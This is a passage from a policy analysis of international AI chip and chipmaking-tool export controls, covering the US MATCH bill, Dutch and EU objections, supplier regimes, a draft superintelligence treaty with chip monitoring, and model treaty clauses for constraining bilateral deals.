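Part of the substitute is openly commercial. It bars officials from granting an extension that would harm American companies' technological lead over allied companies. Under another clause, the law does not direct officials to adopt controls that allies do not match in practice. China could cite both provisions in a WTO dispute as evidence that the United States is also protecting its industry.

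### How far the bill has got, and who opposes it

The House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced the bill on 22 April, according to AIP's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act of 2026* (2026). Its supporters then tried to attach it to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for half a century. Tim Scott of the Banking Committee, the last senator whose agreement they needed, agreed on 3 December, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. Two other measures in the same package would block sales of Nvidia's Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months and require a way to track or monitor exported AI chips.

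Congress still had to pass the package, and congressional leaders had not yet released the final text. Eastland reported that toolmakers would need US permission to service restricted machines but would not be banned outright from doing so. The substitute treats servicing the same way. The length of the deadline was less clear. *Netherlands Seeks To Block US Bill Restricting China’s Access To Chipmaking Tools* (Zhang, 2026) describes a Senate version with a 150-day deadline and a possible 90-day extension. VietnamPlus' *Châu Âu lo ngại tác động từ dự luật của Mỹ* also gave the deadline as 150 days, even after Scott had agreed.

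The Dutch government has campaigned openly against the bill. In November it called the bill's reach over ASML's sales unacceptable between partners (Stanciuc, 2026, *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*). Prime Minister Rob Jetten called the bill "extremely unwise" in Paris on 2 December and planned to write to Congress. He argued that existing rules and agreements made the bill unnecessary and that each country should decide its own export controls.

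The European Commission took the same side on 30 November (Euronews' *EU pushes back against US bid to dictate China trade policy* (2026)). Global Times' *US bid to extend China tech curbs comes at allies' expense* quotes the trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, as saying controls between allies "must be agreed, not imposed". He also said there was "no leakage" from Europe. That may be true of smuggling, but the American complaint is mainly about sales and repairs that European rules allow.

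Japan has as much reason to worry, since the bill would also apply to Tokyo Electron and Nikon, but the Japanese government does not appear to have campaigned against it as publicly as the Dutch government has.

*ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026), from the Dutch technology site IO+, estimates that up to $9 billion of ASML's sales are at risk. ASML expects about 20% of its 2026 sales to come from China, down from 29.1% in 2025. Its finance chief, Roger Dassen, argued in October that the restrictions would speed up China's development of rival machines. The German companies Zeiss and Trumpf, which supply ASML with key components, could lose business too. American toolmakers would probably gain, or at least stop losing service contracts to foreign rivals.

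The best argument for the bill is that a deadline might close the gap it describes, which seven months of European objections have not done. The main objection is that it would leave allies with licensing systems but little choice over how to use them. The Netherlands could also struggle to comply in time. The EU's Dual-Use Regulation requires officials to consider the circumstances of each application, and its rules on technical assistance mainly cover weapons and military uses. A general licence requirement for repairs might therefore need a change in EU law.

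### A regime of supplier states

Since Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022, export-control scholars have proposed a new regime without Russia, whose veto limits what the Wassenaar Arrangement can add to its lists. Kevin Wolf, a former head of export administration at the Commerce Department, and Emily Weinstein, then at Georgetown University, set out one of the most developed versions in *COCOM's daughter?* (2022). They wanted a small group of democracies that produce the most important technologies to supplement the existing regimes.

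Wassenaar's purpose is to prevent military build-ups that threaten stability. The new group would also control technology for other reasons, such as China's use of civilian companies to strengthen its armed forces, or the use of surveillance tools against dissidents. Its members would first need to change their laws, because some governments can control only what the existing regimes list. They would then agree on which items to control, licensing policies and enforcement. For example, if the Netherlands refused to sell a lithography machine to a Chinese factory, Japan would not approve the sale of a similar one from Nikon.

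A supplier regime could also include Taiwan, which is not a Wassenaar member. It could incorporate existing understandings between a few suppliers, and members could still make side deals stricter than the common rules.

The regime's great advantage over the MATCH bill is that supplier countries would consent to its rules. A Dutch minister could defend a restriction in parliament as part of a policy the Netherlands had helped to write, and could ask for something in return, such as reliable access to AI chips. But the need for consent also makes the regime difficult to create. There are so few suppliers that each is essential, so any one of them can hold up a decision by continuing to sell. COCOM's members tolerated its vetoes partly because they shared a clear view of the Soviet threat, and today's suppliers agree less about China.

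In *Transatlantic cooperation on AI and national security* (April 2026), the Centre on Regulation in Europe (CERRE), a Brussels think tank, judged that a grand agreement on AI between the United States and Europe was unfeasible for now. CERRE thought a "club" of the EU, the United States and other democracies could work better later, and recommended smaller steps to improve understanding in the meantime. The EU has since joined Pax Silica, which has some of the right members but no common control list and no binding decisions. The dispute over MATCH suggests that a real supplier regime has not become much easier to agree on.

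### Whether aligned controls work better

The value of aligning export controls is hard to measure because governments rarely apply the same control first alone and then together. The controls on chipmaking tools come fairly close to that sequence. The United States restricted its own companies in October 2022, but the Dutch rule took effect only in September 2023. China's share of ASML's machine sales rose from 8% in the first quarter of 2023 to 46% in the third. Some Chinese buyers were probably stocking up before the rule took full effect. But ASML said it was mostly filling old orders for less advanced machines, so the delay explains only part of the increase.

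In October 2025, a bipartisan House committee on China reported that Chinese chipmakers had bought $38 billion of equipment from the five leading toolmakers in 2024, 66% more than in 2022. It blamed differences between American, Dutch and Japanese rules. The figure does not prove this, because three of the five toolmakers are American and many of the tools sold were for ordinary chips. The committee's evidence is stronger where it shows that foreign toolmakers sold to particular Chinese companies that American toolmakers could not supply.

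Aligning export controls also has limits. Although 38 governments matched the American controls on Russia, the KSE Institute, a research centre in Kyiv, found that Russia's imports of goods useful on the battlefield were only about 10% lower in the first ten months of 2023 than before the full-scale war. Many of these goods came through China, Hong Kong and Turkey. This comparison probably understates the controls' effect, because without them Russia might have imported far more to supply its army.

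The case for common controls is stronger for chipmaking tools than for AI chips. A lithography machine is much harder to smuggle than small electronic parts, which are easy to resell through a third country, and its owner needs the manufacturer's parts and engineers for years. Few companies can make a substitute. Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip the DoC of chip-export discretion* reported in April 2026 that China had no domestic equivalent of ASML's immersion machines for volume manufacturing. However, Dassen may be right that denying China the machines gives it more reason to build its own.

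### Stronger EU powers and a single European position

European governments could also respond to American pressure, which now falls mainly on the Dutch government, by deciding more of their export policy together. In its January 2024 white paper, the Commission proposed a forum where senior national officials would coordinate their positions on export controls. It also proposed earlier consultation before a government adopts a national control list. National governments would still make licensing decisions.

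A more ambitious reform would let an EU body decide on the most sensitive licences. Export controls belong to the EU's trade policy, so the EU could pass such a law with the approval of the European Parliament and a qualified majority of governments, normally 15 of the 27 representing 65% of the population. The Netherlands could not legally veto it, but other governments would hesitate to outvote the country with the most at stake, and many would worry about losing control over decisions they regard as part of national security.

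Centralised EU licensing would make it harder for Washington to put pressure on one government at a time, but if Brussels gave way, the concession would apply to all 27 members. The EU would also need officials with the technical knowledge and intelligence that the Dutch authorities have built up around ASML.

Access to chips and models raises a similar problem, because member states that negotiate alone compete with one another. *A Transformative AI Strategy for Europe* (September 2026) addresses this problem. More than a dozen policymakers, economists and AI specialists contributed, including the former competition commissioner Margrethe Vestager and the Nobel laureate Philippe Aghion, although not all of them endorsed every part. The strategy treats guaranteed access to the most capable AI as essential, and concentrates on foreign models because a successful European one would be extremely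 expensive.

Tech.eu's *Europe at "acute risk of marginalisation" unless billions in AI funding committed* (2026) summarises the main recommendations. The EU should commit €100 billion to data centres and attract another €1.5 trillion from private investors, to raise its share of the world's computing capacity from 5% to 15% by 2030. Member states should also form an alliance for AI supply chain security. Hosting more data centres would give Europe bargaining power, since American developers need places to run their models.

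The Centre for Future Generations, another think tank, proposes in *AI preparedness robust policy options for Europe* that the EU map which countries depend on whom for semiconductors and coordinate the use of Europe's own leverage. ASML is the main source of that leverage, but a threat to withhold its machines from Taiwan or the United States is hard to use because doing so would hurt the EU's own supply of AI chips.

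An alliance of member states could agree on what to ask for, but it could not replace the EU in a binding deal on chip trade, because its members would still need EU authorisation. A single EU deal would avoid that problem and would normally replace member states' own deals on the same subject. It would also have prevented the 2025 split between ten favoured and 17 capped members, if the United States had been willing to sign one.

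The MATCH bill may test European unity. The French trade minister said that all EU instruments remained available. The most relevant is the 2023 anti-coercion law, which lets the EU retaliate against a country that uses trade measures to force a policy on a member state. MATCH seems to qualify, since it threatens Dutch exports unless the Netherlands changes its rules. The Commission normally has up to four months to investigate, and the Council then has eight to ten weeks to decide. The EU could probably finish within 240 days, but not within 150.

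### China's objection to closed groups

The Chinese government opposes common controls that it has no part in writing. In its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023, it rejected "drawing ideological lines or forming exclusive groups" to hold back other countries' AI. It made a broader version of the argument in 2021 by sponsoring a UN General Assembly resolution against undue restrictions on exporting technology to developing countries for peaceful use. The resolution passed by 78 votes to 53, with 32 abstentions. Most Western governments voted against it because they saw it as an attack on the existing export-control regimes.

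Chinese commentators also argue that such controls harm the allies. The state-run Global Times quoted Xin Qiang of Fudan University as warning that America's growing use of extraterritorial measures could undermine trust between allies. European ministers have recently made a similar argument.

China's own export restrictions on rare earths weaken its position, and a group that exists to keep technology from China's armed forces could not sensibly give China a vote. But the 2021 vote shows that many governments without a chip industry share the concern. For them, a supplier regime could be as one-sided as the AI Diffusion Rule, except that several governments would set the tiers instead of one. A closed group also gives China an opportunity to supply the countries left out.

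### A call for testing and international oversight

Some governments have proposed rules open to every country. On 21 September 2026, the leaders of Norway and Finland, with colleagues from 18 other countries and the European Commission, launched the statement *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). By the next day the number of countries had grown to 21, including Australia, Canada, Germany, Kenya, the Netherlands, Singapore, South Africa and the UAE.

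They want AI companies to accept mandatory testing before release and to give qualified outside evaluators enough access to assess the risks. They also say governments should coordinate standards, report serious incidents to one another, and make sure every region has access to expertise and trusted testing. Finally, they want UN members to "explore creating" an institution that could set standards, enable verification and call states together when AI reaches certain capability levels.

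The statement is not binding. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) reports that the statement does not create an agency, define capability levels or set up a testing system. It does not cover export licences, so it does not affect current bilateral deals on chips. But if governments turned it into a treaty requiring members to share incident reports, a member that promised another government to keep such incidents secret would risk breaking the treaty.

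Its greatest strength is its membership, which includes both countries that make chips or chipmaking tools and countries that only buy AI. Several signatories also belong to Pax Silica. Its weakness is that the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India had not signed by 22 September, according to *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026). Most of the companies that would have to submit to testing are American or Chinese. A year earlier, a White House official had told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected centralised international control of AI.

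The signatories still have some influence without Washington. The EU can already require testing of models sold in its market, and other signatories could adopt similar rules. Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, said in September that he wanted to broker a global agreement during his country's coming G20 presidency.

### A draft treaty with chip monitoring

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian nonprofit that fears superhuman AI could cause human extinction, has gone much further and drafted a complete treaty. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, published by Aaron Scher and colleagues in November 2025, proposes that a coalition led by the United States and China stop the development of more capable AI until its members think it safe to continue.

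The draft bans training any model with more than 10²⁴ operations, a hundredth of the threshold for model weights in the AI Diffusion Rule. It would allow training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations under monitoring. To enforce these limits, governments would find existing AI chips and move any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s to declared sites, where inspectors could check how the owners used it. The coalition would also track new chips from the factory.

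A cluster of 16 H100s running at 40% of peak speed performs about 6.3 × 10¹⁵ operations a second. It would take about five years to reach 10²⁴ operations, so a developer could hardly break the ban with a cluster small enough to escape monitoring. It could reach 10²² in 18 days. Someone could still try to link many small hidden clusters, which is one reason the draft also provides for inspections and whistleblower protection.

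Bilateral chip deals could continue under such a treaty only if the chips went to monitored sites and were used for permitted work. A promise to supply 100,000 chips for training new frontier models would conflict with the treaty.

The draft's main attraction is that it would bind China as well as the United States. Each government could accept limits knowing that its rival had the same ones, and inspectors could check compliance so that neither had to trust the other. Tracking chips is more practical than tracking software because chip production is concentrated in a few factories. The measure before Congress may introduce some of the tracking tools even without the draft, and Nvidia has announced that some foreign data-centre customers must use software that can show where its processors are.

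Better algorithms are a serious problem for the treaty because they let developers build more capable models with the same number of operations. The draft therefore also bans research that would help create superhuman AI. Verifying that ban would be much harder than counting chips, and would mean monitoring researchers as well as data centres. Scher and colleagues accept that the political will for their agreement does not yet exist.

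### The designs compared

| Design | Who decides | Effect on existing bilateral deals | Best argument | Main objection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Diffusion Rule: one supplier caps chip sales by country group | The US government | They remain, but extra chips depend on a new arrangement with Washington | Buyers can read the terms in advance | It divides allies, and Washington can withdraw it alone |
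| MATCH bill: allies copy US controls on tools by a deadline | Congress sets the standard, and US officials judge whether allies meet it | It replaces the 2023 understanding with the Netherlands and Japan | It could close the gap between toolmakers quickly | Allies lose much of their control over their own exports |
| Supplier regime: producers agree on common controls | Members together on items and policy, each government on its licences | It could absorb understandings between a few suppliers | Governments help write the rules they apply | Any essential supplier can block it, and countries outside have no say |
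| Stronger EU powers: common licensing and one position on access | EU institutions, mostly by majority | An EU deal takes the place of member states' own deals | Outsiders cannot pick off one government at a time | Governments want to keep decisions that affect their security |
| The 21-country call: mandatory testing and a possible oversight body | UN members, if they negotiate one | None yet; a later duty to report incidents could limit secrecy promises | It includes countries that only buy AI | The United States and China have not signed |
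| Draft treaty on superintelligence: limits on training and monitoring of chips | A coalition led by the United States and China | Chips can go only to monitored sites for permitted work | It binds both rivals and provides for verification | It lacks political support and requires intrusive checks on research |

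## Writing a rule that constrains bilateral deals

Any common regime for chips or models would need a rule on the separate deals its members make. Without one, the ordinary law of treaties applies, and a government that has made two incompatible promises can usually choose which to break. Drafters in other fields have tried having members promise not to make conflicting agreements, requiring advance approval of separate deals, letting members leave when a partner makes a rival deal, and limiting trade with outsiders.

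### A promise not to make conflicting agreements

In Article 8 of the North Atlantic Treaty, NATO's founding treaty of 1949, each member declares that none of its existing agreements conflicts with the treaty and "undertakes not to enter into any international engagement in conflict with this Treaty". The article does not specify who decides whether an agreement conflicts, and it sets no penalty.

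Britain and France had wartime alliances with the Soviet Union, in which they had promised not to join a coalition directed against it. On 31 March 1949, the Soviet government protested that the North Atlantic Treaty broke those promises. The Western governments answered that the treaty was purely defensive. Four days after the protest, Britain and France signed it, including the declaration that they had no conflicting agreements. The Soviet Union cancelled both alliances in 1955, when West Germany joined NATO.

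Article 8 also played no visible part when Turkey, a NATO member, bought a Russian air-defence system in 2017. The United States used its own laws and contracts to expel Turkey from its F-35 fighter programme and later impose sanctions. The purchase probably did not breach Article 8, because the treaty does not require members to buy compatible weapons.

The same promise in an AI regime would therefore be only as strong as the regime's other duties. If members had agreed not to supply a listed chip to certain factories, none could promise that chip to those factories. If they had agreed to share reports of dangerous models, none could promise a partner to keep such reports secret. But if they had only agreed to export "responsibly", hardly any deal would conflict with that duty. Members would probably exempt their intelligence-sharing agreements, many of which are secret. Other governments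 could easily check published treaties, but they might detect a secret promise only from an unusual pattern of licences.

### Approval before signature

The EU has three systems under which a member state must show the Commission a planned agreement with an outside country. The oldest is in Article 103 of the 1957 Euratom Treaty, which governs civil nuclear energy. A state sends in its draft, and the Commission has one month to object to any clause that would impede the treaty's application. The state may not conclude the agreement until it has met the objections or complied with a ruling by the EU Court of Justice.

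The European Commission's *Recomendación (Euratom) 2016/538 de la Comisión* (2016), its guidance on Article 103, applies the procedure to any agreement, whatever it is called. The one-month period starts only when the file is complete. The guidance also suggests that states include a clause giving Euratom law priority in a conflict. This is good drafting because the outside country accepts that priority when it signs.

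Hungary used the procedure for its agreement with Russia to build two reactors at Paks. Energiaklub's *Correspondence between Hungarian Government and the Commission* (2014) records that Hungary sent the draft on 10 December 2013. The Commission replied on 14 January that it had found no obstacle under Article 103, and Hungary signed the same day.

That clearance did not cover the rest of EU law. Hungary later notified changes to the project, and World Nuclear News' *EC outlines approval grounds for Paks II contract amendments* reported that the Euratom assessment of them was separate from the rules on procurement, competition and the environment. The Court of Justice of the European Union (2025) annulled the Commission's approval of Hungarian state aid for the reactors, ruling that the Commission should have checked whether Hungary could lawfully give the construction work to a Russian company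 without a tender. A government that gets approval for a chip deal would want to know which laws the approval covers.

Slovakia's case is closer to a chip deal because the partner was the United States. In August 2025 the Slovak prime minister said that Washington had already signed a draft agreement on nuclear cooperation, according to TASR's *Fico*. The Commission had no objections, according to TASR's *Sakova*, and the prime minister expected a second agreement to follow. In January 2026 the two governments signed an agreement that includes a large American reactor, according to the U.S. Department of Energy's *U.S. Energy Secretary and Slovakia’s Prime Minister Sign Agreement* (2026). Washington apparently accepts a European check on a technology deal, at least when the check has existed for decades.

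The Commission does not appear to publish how often it objects under Article 103. It has published better figures on energy agreements, which it at first checked only after governments had signed them. The European Commission (2016) reported that member states had notified 124 agreements under a 2012 decision. It doubted the legality of 17, mostly because of EU rules on competition and access to pipelines, and wrote to the nine governments concerned in 2013. By February 2016 some agreements had lapsed, but none of the nine governments had managed to end or renegotiate its agreement. Many agreements had no exit clause, so changing them required the outside country's consent.

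The European Parliament and Council's *Decision (EU) 2017/684* (2017) moved the check to an earlier stage. A government must now tell the Commission before it starts negotiating an energy agreement. For gas and oil agreements, it must also send the Commission the draft once the main terms are settled, and wait for the Commission's assessment before signing. The third system, Regulation 1219/2012, covers investment treaties and requires the Commission's permission both to negotiate and to sign.

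| Rule | Commission's deadline | If the Commission does not answer | Effect of an objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Euratom Treaty, Article 103 | One month | The state has no objection to meet | The state must meet it or go to the Court |
| Decision 2017/684, for gas and oil | 5 weeks to raise doubts, 12 weeks in all for an opinion | Silence counts as no objection | The state must take "utmost account" of it but may still sign |
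| Regulation 1219/2012 | 90 days for each permission | The state has to wait | The state may not go ahead |

The European Commission rarely refused requests outright under the investment regulation. Its *Report on the application of Regulation (EU) No 1219/2012* (2020) counts 304 requests to open negotiations between 2013 and 2019. The Commission granted 241 and refused six, all because the EU was already negotiating with the same country. Governments withdrew 22, and 35 were still undecided. The Commission granted 48 of the 76 requests to sign a finished treaty and refused none.

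Despite these figures, the check had an effect. The Commission changed the treaties rather than blocking them, by making governments include the EU's newer standards on investors' rights and dispute settlement. The delays are more worrying. In 2015 the Commission authorised only one negotiation, because it had put most requests on hold while the EU debated its investment policy. The 90 days also restart when the Commission asks for more information.

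Less is known about the 2017 energy decision. *Update on implementation of the IGA Decision (EU) 2017/684* (Ciszewski, 2018), a presentation by a Commission official, mentions "several notifications" in the first 16 months but no objections. It also notes that the Commission had published no documents on how the decision was working.

The EU has no such procedure for AI chips. If it did, a government would submit any plan to match American limits on chipmaking tools, or to secure a fixed number of chips, before agreeing to it. For models, it would submit any agreement on pre-release testing, including the secrecy terms. Five weeks would be a sensible limit. The investment regulation requires five months' notice before talks and can add up to 90 days after them, by which time a new generation of chips might be on sale. Emergencies would need a faster route, since the American order against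 Anthropic's models lasted only 18 days.

Governments could plausibly keep operational intelligence and military details out of the file. The energy decision offers a useful compromise on commercial secrets by letting a government withhold them from other member states but not from the Commission.

Detection is the weak point, because the system relies on governments to report themselves. In the first three years of the 2012 decision, the European Commission received no notice of any negotiations, although governments were clearly talking to suppliers. An AI regulator could look for unreported deals in export licences and in what chip companies tell their investors.

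### A right to leave if a partner makes a rival deal

The trade agreement between the United States, Mexico and Canada (USMCA), in force since 2020, constrains bilateral deals less directly. Under Article 32.10, a member that wants a free-trade agreement with a "non-market country", which in practice means China, must give the others three months' notice before talks begin. At least 30 days before signing, it must show them the full text, "including any annexes and side instruments" (IELP Blog, *The U.S.-Mexico-Canada (AKA the New NAFTA) Trade Deal*, 2018). If it goes ahead, the other two may end the USMCA on six months' notice and replace it with an agreement between themselves.

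Article 32.10 deters such agreements but does not prohibit them, as Baker McKenzie (2026) notes. It also adds little to the members' legal rights. *The Canada-China FTA in Peril Part I* calls the notice duties "not particularly burdensome" and notes that another article already covers withdrawal. Any member can leave for any reason on six months' notice. Article 32.10 mainly gave Canada and Mexico advance warning of what might make the United States leave.

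In January 2026, Canada agreed to admit 49,000 Chinese electric cars in return for lower Chinese tariffs on its farm goods. The deal was too narrow to count as a free-trade agreement, so Article 32.10 of the USMCA did not apply. President Trump instead threatened a 100% tariff on Canadian goods. In July, the United States refused to renew the USMCA for another 16 years, and the US trade representative gave Canada's ties with China as one reason, according to Global News' *U.S. flags concerns over Canada’s ties to China*. The agreement will still be in force until 2036, with yearly reviews, according to Mondaq's *CUSMA Still In Force Notwithstanding US Decision To Not Renew*.

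Canada has not opened free-trade talks with China since the USMCA took effect, but the clause may not be the reason, because relations between the two countries were bad for most of that time. An updated USMCA could cover more, and CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, has drafted model commitments on economic security for it.

In a chip regime, the trigger could be a promise to supply listed chips or tools to a country the regime restricts. For models, it could be an agreement to hand over weights or give a rival government early access. Members should exempt talks on AI safety and warnings about accidents. Otherwise, Australia might lose its chips because of its planned safety dialogue with China. Members would probably also exempt intelligence contacts with rivals, which governments need in a crisis.

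A breach would be harder to spot under a chip regime than under the USMCA. Legislatures usually have to approve free-trade agreements, so they are hard to keep secret, whereas a government can make a promise about chips privately and carry it out through ordinary licences. The right to leave is also worth most to the member that others depend on, which in a chip regime would be the United States.

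### Conditions on trade with outsiders

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 phases out chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Under Article 4, its members stopped importing the main ones from countries outside the protocol in 1990, and stopped exporting to those countries in 1993. They also banned imports from outsiders of products that contained the chemicals, such as refrigerators. They considered banning goods made with the chemicals but not containing them, which would have included electronics cleaned with CFC solvents, but decided in 1993 that this was not feasible. An outsider could be exempted from the restrictions if it followed the protocol's rules and supplied data to prove it.

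By September 2009 every UN member had joined. The trade restrictions gave countries a strong reason to join, but a fund also helped developing countries pay for the change, and companies had found substitutes, so it is hard to say how much the restrictions achieved alone.

Under the same approach, members of an AI regime would sell listed chips and tools to an outside country only if it accepted the same end-use checks and reporting as they did. They could also refuse to import servers containing chips from uncooperative outsiders. A ban on AI services produced with such chips would face the same problem that the drafters had with electronics in 1993, because a model's answer does not reveal which processor produced it. For models, the condition makes most sense when applied to weights. Applying it to ordinary online use would cut off whole populations because their governments had refused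 to sign. China could also challenge the restrictions under world trade law unless a security exception covered them.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 constrains nuclear deals by placing a condition on the supplier. Under Article III.2, a member may provide nuclear material, or equipment "especially designed or prepared" to process or use it, to a country without nuclear weapons only if international inspectors can check the material. This condition applies even if the buyer has not joined the treaty. An equivalent rule for AI would let members export chips only to data centres open to inspection, and model weights only to operators whose security the inspectors had approved.

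The words "especially designed or prepared" were too vague to apply until a committee of suppliers published a list of equipment in 1974. Iraq, a treaty member with inspected facilities, still ran a secret enrichment programme in the 1980s, partly with general industrial equipment that was not on the list. Inspectors discovered the programme's extent only after the 1991 Gulf War, and suppliers agreed to control such equipment in 1992. AI regulators would face a similar difficulty with gaming processors and other ordinary chips that people can link together.

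The standard inspection agreement also lets a country withdraw nuclear material from inspection for military uses other than weapons, such as fuel for submarines. No country had done this when Australia and Brazil began to negotiate terms for it in the 2020s. The same exemption in an AI regime would matter immediately, because armies already use ordinary AI chips and adapted versions of commercial models.

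The two treaties also show which kinds of violation can be detected. In 2018 atmospheric scientists reported that emissions of a banned chemical, CFC-11, had been rising since about 2012. They later traced much of the rise to eastern China, and emissions then fell. Chips leave no trace in the air, but inspectors could count them at the factory and again in data centres, much as nuclear inspectors account for uranium. Counting doesn't work for model weights, because a thief who copies them leaves the original in place.

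### A specimen clause

The following clause is illustrative, and no government has proposed it. It combines the Euratom procedure, the five-week period from the energy decision, and a condition on trade with outsiders.

1. An "arrangement" is any understanding with another government, binding or not, that promises, limits or sets conditions on the supply of a listed chip or tool, or on permission to test or hold a listed model. The parties may amend the list by a two-thirds majority.
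2. A party shall send the review panel the full text of a proposed arrangement, with any side letter, and shall not accept it for 35 days. If the panel finds within that time that the arrangement conflicts with this agreement, the party shall not accept it or act on it until it has removed the conflict.
3. A party shall license listed items for a country outside this agreement only if that country accepts the same inspections and reporting as the parties.
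4. Paragraphs 1 to 3 do not cover exchanges of intelligence, or items designed solely for military use. A party that relies on this exemption shall tell the panel in confidence what it has exempted.
5. If a party acts on an arrangement in breach of this article, the other parties may suspend its rights under this agreement.
6. This agreement enters into force when it has been ratified by states whose companies designed two-thirds of the listed chips sold in the previous year.

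### Testing the clause against the usual failures

If a rule's scope is vague, a government can make much the same deal under another description, as Canada did when it bargained over cars and farm goods without a free-trade agreement. ECIJA's *Restrictions to entering into Trade Agreements with other Countries* (2020) criticised the USMCA for a related fault, that each member decides by its own criteria which countries count as non-market economies. The specimen clause is more precise about chips, since a list can use measurable limits such as processing performance. Companies will design chips just below those limits, so members must be able to change the limits quickly. The two-thirds vote prevents a single member from blocking changes, as Russia can in the Wassenaar Arrangement. The Montreal Protocol similarly lets a majority tighten limits on chemicals already covered and bind every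 member.

The clause works less well for models. A deal on pre-release testing covers models that do not exist when the governments sign it, so no list can name them. The list would have to describe them by the computing power used in training or by their results in tests for dangerous abilities, and better algorithms would keep making the computing-power measure out of date.

Governments can also avoid a rule by putting the real bargain in a non-binding side letter. The European Commission saw this problem in energy, and its *Proposal for a Decision of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016) would have obliged member states to submit non-binding texts, but the final decision only allows them to do so. Ciszewski acknowledged a year later that such texts can have a similar effect to binding agreements. The specimen clause expressly covers non-binding texts, so the Netherlands would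 have had to submit its 2023 understanding with the United States and Japan.

The rule would still miss any promise that officials make by telephone and never write down. It would also miss requests like the one the United States made in September 2026, when it asked its own developers to withhold new models from Britain, because that involved no arrangement with another government. To cover such requests, the regime would need a separate duty not to interrupt agreed access except under published rules.

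An exemption can defeat the rule if the government that benefits also decides how far the exemption extends. Paragraph 4 limits this risk by basing the exemption on the item rather than the buyer. A defence ministry that wanted 100,000 ordinary AI chips would still have to submit the deal, because nobody designed those chips solely for military use. A lightly adapted commercial model is harder to classify, but the panel would at least learn that a party had claimed the exemption for it. The largest military powers, however, may refuse to tell the panel anything about such models. If they insisted on deciding for themselves what their security requires, as the United States does at the World Trade Organization, the clause would lose most of its force.

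The most serious way the rule could fail is if the main supplier stays out. The Arms Trade Treaty, which regulates exports of conventional weapons, has been in force since 2014 without the United States, the world's largest arms exporter. The Montreal Protocol guarded against this by taking effect only after ratification by countries that accounted for two-thirds of the world's consumption of the chemicals it regulates. Paragraph 6 uses the same approach. American companies design most AI chips, so the agreement could not take effect without the United States, and buyers would not be bound while the United States could still bargain freely.

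The drawback is that the United States could prevent the agreement from ever starting. It might join to stop its partners from making rival deals with China, but it would give up much of its freedom to use licences in other disputes. Even as a member, it would have little to fear from paragraph 5, because partners that suspended its rights would risk their own supply of chips.

The EU could adopt a version of paragraph 2 for its own members without waiting for the United States. The Commission would replace the panel, and the rule would cover a member state's promises to the United States, but not American promises to the member state. The words "binding or not" would be the hardest part to get adopted, since the Parliament and the Council refused to accept a duty covering non-binding deals even for gas.
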